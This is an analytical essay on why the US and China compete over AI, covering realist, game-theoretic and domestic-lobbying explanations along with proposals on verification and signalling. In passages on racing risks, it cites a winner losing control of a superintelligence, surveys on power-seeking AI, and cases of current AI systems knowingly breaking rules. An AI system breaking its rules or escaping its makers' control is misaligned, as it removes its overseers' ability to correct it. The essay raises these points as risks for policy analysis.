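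Another experiment grouped the boys by their supposed preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and tested what they were trying to achieve when they awarded points. One set of options ranged from 7 points for a boy's own group and 1 for the other, to 19 for his own and 25 for the other. A boy who cared only about how much his group received would choose 19. The boys tended to choose closer to the 7-and-1 end, where their group got less but still got more than the other group. This resembles the concern with relative gains that realists attribute to states, but the boys showed it without having an enemy or anything to fear.

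Mercer concluded that states would compete even without a history of hostile dealings, because people who identify with a state will compare it with others and want it to do better than they do. Contact between states might therefore strengthen their rivalry, rather than weaken it as Wendt hoped it could, by giving each side someone to compare itself with.

The experiments show that favouritism is easy to produce, but not that it leads to fear or violence, and many of the boys' choices were close to an even split. Later experiments by Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues found that the bias largely disappeared when participants' own pay no longer depended on what other members gave them. People may favour their group partly because they expect the same treatment in return, and constructivists study shared expectations of this kind.

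Mercer's argument helps explain why officials want a lead in AI even when they cannot say how large a lead would be enough. It does not explain why Americans fear a Chinese lead much more than a British or French one, since it treats all three countries as outsiders.

### Why AI makes the uncertainty worse

During the Cold War, each superpower could photograph and count the other's missile silos, but AI capability is much harder to measure. Rendall and colleagues observe that existing measures are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments can reach different conclusions about who is ahead. In a crisis, both might believe that they would win a war. One might also enter the confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already disabled some of its forces.

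Aerial photographs of a data centre show its size and something about its power supply, but not which models it trains or whether those models are for military or commercial use. Estimates of the American lead vary even when they are based on public tests of models that anyone can try, and governments know much less about unreleased models.

If a small lead in AI keeps growing, AI may also change the balance of power faster than armies can. Copeland argues that declining states are especially nervous because they expect to be less able to defend themselves later, and that dominant powers have regularly attacked rising ones or turned to hard-line policies before it was too late. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might therefore sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres. Rendall and colleagues think this unlikely for now, because policymakers tend to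 dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would grow if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves. Many of the world's advanced chips also come from Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over even without AI.

In their chapters of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are guessing at each other's abilities, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage replies that speed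 itself is dangerous because it rewards companies and countries that cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competitors who believe that the winner will dominate the loser have strong reasons to hide their best work.

### Aschenbrenner's case for keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the most influential policy conclusion from such fears in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead of China. He took this view because he expected AI to automate AI research and soon afterwards produce superintelligence, which would compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compared the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, which had far better technology and destroyed a large Iraqi army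 while losing only a few hundred soldiers.

He also gave a safety reason. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right, for example by spending extra months on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Washington could then use its position of strength to establish an international safety regime. Amodei's September 2026 argument for keeping the largest possible lead has much the same structure.

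Aschenbrenner's case is only partly realist. He cared who won because he feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, whereas the five assumptions would give China equal reason to fear an American victory. The plan is also difficult in practice, because a country can safely give up part of its lead only if it knows how large the lead is. If American officials cannot tell whether they are two months ahead or ten, they will be reluctant to give up any of it, and a president told that every month counts might never choose to slow down.

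### Fearon's doubt about a decisive advantage

In another chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon questions whether arriving first would bring military dominance. He argues that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, about 7% of the population of the United States, and thousands fewer warheads, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon compares wars between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may prevail over the stronger one.

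AI could change this in only two ways. The first is by enabling its owner to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in a single surprise attack. The attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store at about the same time, and thousands of machines would have to work correctly in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could use decoys to make the weapons harder to find. However intelligent the system, it would have no test data for estimating its chance of success.

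Alternatively, AI could provide an almost perfect defence. An opponent could respond with underwater drones, missiles that change course at random, or small bombs smuggled into the country in advance. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against Russian airfields.

If he is right, the Gulf War is a poor guide, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Extra wealth from AI would not let either the United States or China conquer the other. In the earlier calculation, the possible loss would be nearer 100 than 10,000, so weak suspicions would no longer justify extreme precautions. Governments could then safely compete less hard, even if they still distrusted each other completely.

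But Fearon's claim is limited. He allows that better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and that any threat to the nuclear deterrent could set off a costly and dangerous build-up to restore it. He makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, and takes no position on AI that acts for itself. His argument also covers only conquest and the coercion of nuclear states over vital interests, so it does not address a government's fear of losing markets, allies or influence, which are a large part of what the United States and China compete for.

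Critics can also say that nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount the threat because it is hard to define, when a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. But Fearon also points to limits that would hold for any intelligence, such as the laws of physics and information unavailable to it.

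Officials may act on the fear of a decisive advantage even if such an advantage is impossible. Karl Mueller, writing in the same RAND collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might attack first. Evidence that its submarines remain hidden could calm that government without making it trust its rival. Beliefs about technology therefore matter even if realists are right about how the world works.

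### Racing on realist premises

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept much of the realist view, including that power may shift quickly, that governments will fear such shifts, and that rules are hard to enforce between sovereign states. They conclude that a race to superintelligence would endanger the states that entered it, for three reasons. At most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. The race could start a war, possibly a nuclear one. The winner might also lose control of its superintelligence, which would then hold the dominant position both governments had sought.

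The last of these dangers is new. A government will accept more risk the more it fears losing. If it is in a hurry, it has less time for alignment research, will find it harder to work with its rival on safety, and is likely to keep its work secret from critics who might find mistakes.

Rendall and colleagues also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. It works only if China lets the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accepts American terms or is overthrown without unacceptable losses. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. An American monopoly could also give a would-be dictator in the United States the power that Aschenbrenner feared China would have.

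The strength of their argument against racing depends on how likely a loss of control is. Suppose an American official gives the United States a 70% chance of winning a race, and thinks that whoever wins has a 20% chance of losing control. The official should then expect a 56% chance of a controlled American victory, a 24% chance of a controlled Chinese victory and a 20% chance of a disaster for both countries. If the winner's chance of losing control is only 1%, the figures are about 69%, 30% and 1%, and the risk of losing control hardly affects the decision.

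Nobody can measure the probability that a hurried developer would lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite cases in which current systems have knowingly broken rules. Both are reasons to take the risk seriously, but neither establishes how likely it is.

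An offensive realist could accept the higher figure and still want to race. If China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, American restraint gives up the chance of winning without removing the risk of a Chinese accident. Rendall and colleagues answer that China does not yet appear to be racing, a claim that depends on evidence about Chinese aims, and that an American race could push China to start. They admit that a treaty might be impossible to verify and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

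Their more modest proposal, that states share methods that make AI safer, does not depend on trust, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI reliably follow instructions also makes it more useful to an army, whereas permissive action links did not make Soviet missiles more effective. An American official would therefore have to weigh a smaller risk of a Chinese accident against a stronger Chinese military.

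## The rationalist view: interests stay fixed but beliefs can change

Rationalists treat each government's interests as fixed and focus on what each expects the other to do. They accept that Washington and Beijing may never like each other, but think the two could compete less if each had better evidence about the other. On this view, an American official who opposes a pause in AI only because China might use it to overtake the United States might accept one given good evidence that China would pause too.

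In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained the problem with a story from Rousseau. Hunters who trap a stag together will all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one may leave because he fears that another will misunderstand the plan, give in to temptation or doubt someone else in the group. If he voices his suspicion, the others become more likely to leave too.

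Arguments for racing often leave out the possibility that both sides hold back. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson compared what would happen if only Britain built a railway there, if only Russia did, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, but as Jervis points out, he never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build. People who ask only whether America or China should win the AI race make the same omission.

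### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argues that two conditions determine how severe a security dilemma is. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If attack does, even a peaceful state has reason to arm early and strike first, but if defence does, two states can both be safe. The second is whether outsiders can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. If they can, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by buying only defensive arms. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and outsiders can't tell the two kinds of preparation apart. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), stresses that these conditions vary while anarchy stays the same, so the prospects for cooperation vary too.

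Whether AI meets the first condition depends on what a state might attack. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI, defence keeps the advantage against conquest. Attacks on AI projects may be easier. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that an attacker could use cheap methods, such as hacking or sabotage, and choose the least protected point. He also thinks the size and variety of the American industry make it hard to cripple. But if a small lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, each side would gain by moving first, as it does when attack has the advantage, and neither could feel safe in second place.

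AI does badly on the second condition. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, study a related distinction, between military and civilian uses. A self-steering cargo ship could carry missile launchers and look like any other cargo ship. Inspectors who visit a nuclear power station learn little about the host country's other weapons, but inspectors trying to learn what an AI model is for might have to see its algorithms, training data and the plans for using it. A government may prefer an arms race to revealing so much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of hard-to-distinguish uses and revealing inspections a "dead zone" for arms control.

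They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would require military AI to carry verifiable marks or run on separate hardware. Honest states could then show what their systems were for. A state that wanted to deceive the others could still leave off the marks, so the cartel would need a way to find unmarked military systems.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that states cannot control AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. With present methods, a project to build it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Inspectors would also expose fewer secrets, because no economy yet depends on superintelligence. They admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken this argument. Another difficulty is that companies already build such data centres for commercial models. Satellite images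 would show the buildings but not whether the next model was meant to be superintelligent, so an agreement would need inspectors or monitoring devices inside.

### Spirals and failures of deterrence

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two ways states come into conflict. In the spiral model, each side wants only security, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility and takes more precautions in response. In the deterrence model, one side is aggressive and acts when it doubts the other's strength or resolve. People often cite the years before 1914 as a spiral and Hitler's advances in the 1930s as a failure of deterrence.

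The right policy toward a frightened state is wrong for an aggressive one. Threats and arms confirm a frightened state's fears, while concessions may calm it. An aggressive state treats concessions as weakness and asks for more, and only firmness will stop it. The factories of a separate Chinese chip industry look the same whether planners are building them out of fear or to dominate others with AI. If the planners are afraid, tighter American controls will make them build faster, and looser ones might slow them down. If they mean to dominate, looser controls will help them do it.

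Some measures are useful whichever model is correct. Mueller recommends making data centres and networks harder to disable and making attacks easier to trace, since neither poses much threat to others. He warns that other measures involve unavoidable trade-offs. Sharing technology, for example, may reduce a rival's suspicion but also makes the rival more capable.

### How much trust restraint requires

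Simple game theory can show how confident a government must be before restraint makes sense. Suppose two governments each choose between restraint and racing. A government receives R if both choose restraint, T if it races alone, P if both race, and S if it alone chooses restraint. Let p be its estimate of the probability that the other will choose restraint.

On average, restraint then brings pR + (1 − p)S and racing brings pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

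p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is the advantage of restraint if the other side restrains too, and the right side is its cost if the other side races, each multiplied by how likely that is. If R exceeds T and P exceeds S, restraint pays when

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

This is Rousseau's stag hunt, which some writers call a trust dilemma. If T exceeds R instead, while P still exceeds S, a government does better by racing, whatever the other does, so no amount of trust is enough to make restraint its best choice. If both governments still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

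| Situation | R | T | P | S | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer mutual restraint | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| The same, but restraining alone is disastrous | 4 | 3 | 1 | −5 | about 86% |
| The same as the first, but the winner may lose control | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| Racing alone is best | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | none is enough |

The numbers are invented, but each change corresponds to an argument people make about AI. People who warn that the loser will be dominated are saying that S is very low, and people who warn that even the winner may lose control are saying that T is low. An official who accepts both warnings, with T at 1 and S at −5, needs to be about 67% confident that the other side will cooperate, so he may vote to race even if he wants a treaty more than his colleagues do.

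A government can also act alone to make S less bad. Jervis argues that states which can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of danger. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the country had this margin of safety, while supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. In AI, a government might gain a margin by strengthening its cyber defences and keeping the capacity to resume development quickly. This safety must be passive, because a state that is safe through being much stronger than everyone else gives the others more reason to fear it.

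### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They grant the premises of the case for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all to survive. From these premises they derive much the same dangers as Rendall and colleagues: war, loss of control and dictatorship at home. They add that a rival could keep up by spying, and that only a very rapid jump in ability, the hardest kind to control, would bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

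If so, verification could be enough. The payoffs would stay the same, but each side would see if the other started to race, so each would be more confident that the other was holding back. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. (The table they print fits their description only if the second country's payoff is listed first.) By the formula above, restraint is then the better choice for a country that is more than one-ninth (about 11%) confident that the other will hold back, which supports their view that verification "could be far from perfect".

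Another example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. The United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States does not. It regards a Chinese success as no better than a loss of control, so it builds. Holding back would make sense only if it were more than 90% sure that China would do the same. The required confidence differs between the two examples because holding back alone is only slightly worse than mutual racing in the first, but as bad as any other outcome in the second. The second fits Katzke and Futerman's premises better, since a state without superintelligence would be at the mercy of one that had it. Their case for imperfect verification therefore depends on the other dangers of building, such as war and domestic takeover, being large. If these raised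 the chance of disaster from building to 50%, it would be enough for the United States to be 50% sure that China would hold back.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), finds that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only under some conditions. In its model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because the technology spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

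A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of coming first. If that gain exceeds the shared risk, c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the game is a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. By the earlier formula, restraint is then the better choice for a country whose confidence that the other will hold back is at least the gain divided by c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so that the gain is 20. If c is 10, both countries accelerate however much they trust each other. If c is 40, a country does better to hold back when it is at least 50% confident that the other will too.

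The two papers therefore differ on whether the dangers of racing to superintelligence outweigh the benefits of winning. Katzke and Futerman hold that they do, while Abraham and colleagues leave the question open. The papers also mean different things by restraint. For Katzke and Futerman, it means that states do not build superintelligence at all. In the RAND model, somebody always develops AGI, and restraint only makes the process safer. Evidence about how hard advanced AI is to control would do more to settle their disagreement than evidence about Chinese or American goodwill.

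*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how dangerous superintelligence would have to be to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, compared with nobody building superintelligence, the chance of catastrophe has to pass 10%. If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, the chance has to pass 50%. An agreement can still be hard to reach in a stag hunt, because each side must be confident enough that the other will stop. On the post's nine-to-one payoffs, with losing as bad as winning is good, a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 11% must be about 90% confident that the other side will stop. At 20%, it needs to be only about 44% confident. A few alarming accidents could therefore help an agreement as much as years of building trust, by raising governments' estimates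 of the danger.

In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let development continue over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each, and let countries earn money from AI in the meantime. Cooperation can then survive even in a prisoner's dilemma, if careful development earns enough more than accelerating alone before AGI arrives. Suppose that accelerating alone is worth 10 more than restraint when AGI arrives, and that a country must choose one course for the whole period. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to earn about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone, and if the chance is 50%, it has to earn 10 more. A belief that AGI is close can therefore end cooperation between governments whose aims have not changed. Threats to punish cheating help, but only if each side can detect the other's cheating.

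The RAND model also assumes that both countries have the same information and judge the risks the same way. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one because rationalists blame much of the rivalry on what governments do not know about each other. Giving countries more options can also make the outcome worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage, though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth.

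### Signals that an aggressor would not send

A government that wants restraint needs more than speeches to show it, because an aggressor can make the same speeches. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the best-known answer to this problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He argues that states can reassure each other with costly signals, gestures that a trustworthy state would be willing to make but an untrustworthy one would avoid because it would lose too much.

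Sacrifice alone does not make a gesture credible. Take a cautious government with the payoffs in the table's first row and an ambitious one with those in the last row. Without trust, both types race and receive 1. Suppose a gesture would persuade the other side to restrain. The cautious government would then restrain too and receive 4, so it would give up as much as 3 to make the gesture. The ambitious one would race alone and receive 5, so it would give up as much as 4. The ambitious government would therefore be willing to make any sacrifice that the cautious one would.

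Admitting inspectors is different, because a cheat loses more by it than an honest government does. Suppose that inspections lower either type's payoff by 1 because secrets are lost, and that the other side resumes racing if inspectors uncover a hidden project. The cautious government ends up with 3, up from 1. The ambitious government also does better by admitting inspectors, but only if they have less than a 75% chance of finding its project. If their chance is higher than that, the other side can treat a refusal as evidence that the government is ambitious.

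By this standard, most of what the two governments have exchanged on AI reveals little about their intentions. A channel for reporting AI incidents, such as the one they announced in September 2026, may be useful in an emergency, but either type of government would agree to it. Allowing H200 chips to be sold to China reduces the American advantage somewhat, but Chinese officials can attribute the decision to Nvidia's wish for customers. The United States would send a more convincing signal by giving up something that only a government bent on domination would badly miss, and that was small enough for the country to survive losing if China turned out to be hostile.

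Mueller adds several reasons why even good signals may fail. Reputations change slowly, and a suspicious audience can nearly always find an action that fits its suspicions. Racing aggressively makes it harder to reassure a rival, but slowing down may not change many minds. Promised benefits can be withdrawn, so they work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. Some strategists suggest leaving American data centres open to attack so that China could punish a betrayal, but Mueller thinks this would be physically and politically difficult.

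*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical contact and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. If AI safety methods are similarly complex, governments may need some trust before they can share them, which would make sharing them a difficult first signal.

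### What a change of identity would add

In the last row of the table, where T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, better information would not change either government's choice, because each would rather race even if it were certain that the other would hold back. An agreement could restrain them only by adding a penalty or reward that changed the payoffs.

Wendt's claim that interaction can change identities, and with them interests, suggests another way to reach mutual restraint. Suppose each government comes to care about the other's results and adds w times the other's payoff to its own. If the other government shows restraint, restraint is now worth 3 + 3w and racing is still worth 5 because the other receives nothing, so restraint is better when w exceeds 2/3. If the other government races, restraint is worth 5w and racing is worth 1 + w, so restraint is better when w exceeds 1/4. When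 w exceeds 2/3, therefore, showing restraint is better for a government whatever the other does, and it doesn't need trust or inspectors.

This second calculation illustrates the constructivist claim but is not evidence that such a change can happen. A weight of 2/3 is also very high. A government would have to count a loss to the other country as two-thirds as bad as an equal loss to its own, and few governments give even close allies that much weight.

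Hostility has a stronger effect. If w is negative, a government counts the other's losses as gains. In the table's first row, where restraint required only 50% confidence, restraint is now worth 4 + 4w when the other government also shows restraint, while racing is still worth 3. Once w falls below −1/4, racing is better even against a government that shows restraint, and a solvable trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Verification might therefore work between governments that are indifferent to each other but fail between moderately spiteful ones. Rationalists can describe this result, but they cannot explain how the spite arose because they take interests as given.

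### Telling changed beliefs from changed interests

If the two countries did restrain themselves in AI, nobody could tell at first whether their interests had changed or their beliefs about each other had, because either change would produce the same restraint. The difference would appear when circumstances changed.

One way to test whether a government's interests have changed is to see how it behaves when monitoring weakens. If it starts a secret project soon after inspectors lose access, its interests probably had not changed, and fear of discovery had been holding it back. If it continues to restrain itself, the evidence is less clear. It may have come to care about the other side, or it may be in a trust dilemma and still be confident, after years of clean inspections, that the other side is complying. It would be more telling if officials concluded that they could safely win by cheating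 and still chose not to.

A change of leaders gives different evidence. A new president or general secretary can read the old inspection reports, so a well-founded belief should survive the change. If restraint ends even though the reports are just as reassuring, it probably depended on what the previous leader wanted or on that leader's personal trust in the other side. If several successors with different politics maintain restraint even after monitoring weakens, a change in national interests becomes a more plausible explanation.

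What governments stop watching is also informative. The United States does not demand to count British warheads. If American officials cut the budget for watching Chinese data centres while they still could not rule out a hidden project, they would be treating China more as they treat Britain. Internal records would also help, since an official who writes that the other side would be caught if it cheated is describing a belief, while one who objects to a profitable plan because it would harm the other country is expressing an interest.

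Such evidence may take years to appear, because without monitoring outsiders cannot easily see whether restraint has survived. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case of rivals accepting restraint because they recognised a shared danger. The convention opened for signature in 1972 with no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

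## The domestic-interests view: the race was promoted by those who gain from it

On the domestic-interests view, those who gain from a rivalry promote the belief in it. Rationalists expect governments to compete less if they get better evidence about each other, but on this view the evidence a government receives may be slanted. Much of what American officials hear about AI, for example, comes from companies that build it, sell chips for it or hope to supply it to the armed forces. The view could apply to any country, but the researchers who have developed it for AI apply it mainly to the United States, where they think people with a stake in the race narrative did most to create and spread it.

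### From a warning to an accusation

Researchers worried about race talk well before ChatGPT. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the dangers of talking about a race, of running one, and of somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone could do harm by making countries less willing to cooperate and by starting the race it described. A real race would also tempt developers to cut corners on safety and would raise the risk of conflict. They thought the talk had some basis, because companies were already competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

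Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has since gone further. In his 2026 book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he examines the full race narrative, in which superintelligence is the goal, and concludes that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

His conclusion concerns who spread the story, but the title adds that the story is false. Whether it is false depends on what China is doing, since "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", as a critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts it. The accusation also applies only to the full narrative, so someone could accept it and still believe that the two countries compete hard over chips, weapons and markets. Graylin takes roughly this position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He accepts that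 the competition is real and that American concerns are genuine, but thinks that Washington has built its strategy on an incomplete understanding of them.

### Who spread the story

In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on how people in the technology industry have used the race narrative to influence American policy. One co-author presented much of the paper's argument to general readers in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

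The account starts in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence and technology circles took notice. According to a New Yorker report that the article cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch, so the episode is better evidence that Altman tried to influence the government than that he succeeded.

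In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, while Facebook was courting the Chinese government, he had jogged through Tiananmen Square. The change suggests that his statements about China depended partly on his company's needs at the time. But China had published its AI plan in the meantime, which would have given anyone a reason to reconsider.

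Companies that sell to the armed forces had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Alex Karp of Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, said that either America would own AI or its adversaries would. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022 and that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

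The National Security Commission on AI, a government body, may have done more to promote the race than any advertisement. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry. In 2021 the commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Some of its staff and advisers later helped make policy.

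The evidence in this account consists of public statements, contracts, donations and careers, arranged by date. It can establish who said what, when, and what they stood to gain, but not that officials would have decided differently without the companies' influence. Pentagon spending on AI might have doubled anyway, because AI was improving quickly and China was investing in it too. To isolate the companies' influence, researchers would need a comparison, such as one between legislators the companies lobbied and similar legislators they did not. Internal memos that recorded officials changing their minds after a meeting would also help.

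*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes recurring themes in the Senate's 2023–2024 hearings on AI oversight and comes a little closer to showing that industry persuaded senators. Industry witnesses linked the free development of AI to American values, and several senators then made the same connection. This order is consistent with persuasion, but the senators may already have held that opinion. They also appealed to national pride for other purposes, as when Senator Amy Klobuchar spoke of regulating AI through the "American way of putting things in place".

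The critics have connections too. Transformer's main funder is the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funded two of the research organisations that the article says shaped President Biden's AI policy. The article discloses this. The connection does not make the account wrong, but it suggests that most people in this debate have a stake in it.

### How a few groups can mislead a country

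In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder asked why great powers such as imperial Germany and Japan kept expanding until stronger states united against them. Part of his answer is that a war of expansion can harm a country but benefit some of the people in it. Arms makers, officers and colonial officials receive much of the benefit, while all taxpayers share the cost. Few taxpayers will organise to save a small sum each, but an arms maker's survival may depend on the decision. Such groups also tend to know more than the people who might contradict them, so an admiral, for example, can exaggerate the strength of a foreign fleet.

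Usually no group is strong enough to set policy alone, so several groups trade support, which political scientists call logrolling. In Germany before 1914, the navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet and large landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain, so they backed each other. The fleet alarmed Britain and the tariffs angered Russia, and Germany ended up with more enemies than either group had wanted. To justify such programmes, their supporters told the public that the country was in danger and that expansion would make it safer. Many leaders came to believe these claims after enough repetition, and the others still had to answer to a public that believed them.

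Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI. Much of the lobbying about China comes from the technology industry, which has privileged information and stands to gain from competitive policies. They suspect that some of the people lobbying believe what they say, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Snyder's mechanism can work without anyone lying, because an executive who sincerely overrates the Chinese threat will be more useful to his company than one who does not, and the company may be more likely to send him to Washington.

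Logrolling fits parts of American policy well. The 2025 AI Action Plan offers developers fewer regulations, data-centre builders faster permits, and contractors more government purchases, especially by the Pentagon. Each group has little reason to oppose what the others want, and "winning the race" justifies it all. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, the war historian Sir Lawrence Freedman shows more generally how states can become locked in competitions that owe as much to domestic pressures as to any real geopolitical need.

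Snyder's own comparison of countries gives some reason for doubt, though. He found that democracies were less prone to such myths than countries where a few powerful groups divided control between them, because voters harmed by the resulting policies can remove a government and open debate can expose false claims. Some of these checks exist in AI. Anyone can test many Chinese models, so an American company cannot exaggerate their abilities for long. It can more easily exaggerate what Chinese leaders intend, or what its own unreleased models will soon be able to do.

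The same mechanism could operate in China, as Zeng's account of Beijing's appeals to provinces and companies suggests.

### An argument against regulation

Companies have used the race narrative to ask for many things, most often that the government not regulate them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traces this use to the mid-2010s in *AI Arms Race 2.0* and finds the same argument in debates over competition law, data privacy and government support for AI development.

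In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

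OpenAI used the argument more widely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that when the government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, the company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Its submission mentions China more than 30 times. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason for, among other things, building data centres faster, using more AI in government and relaxing copyright limits on the material that companies use to train models.

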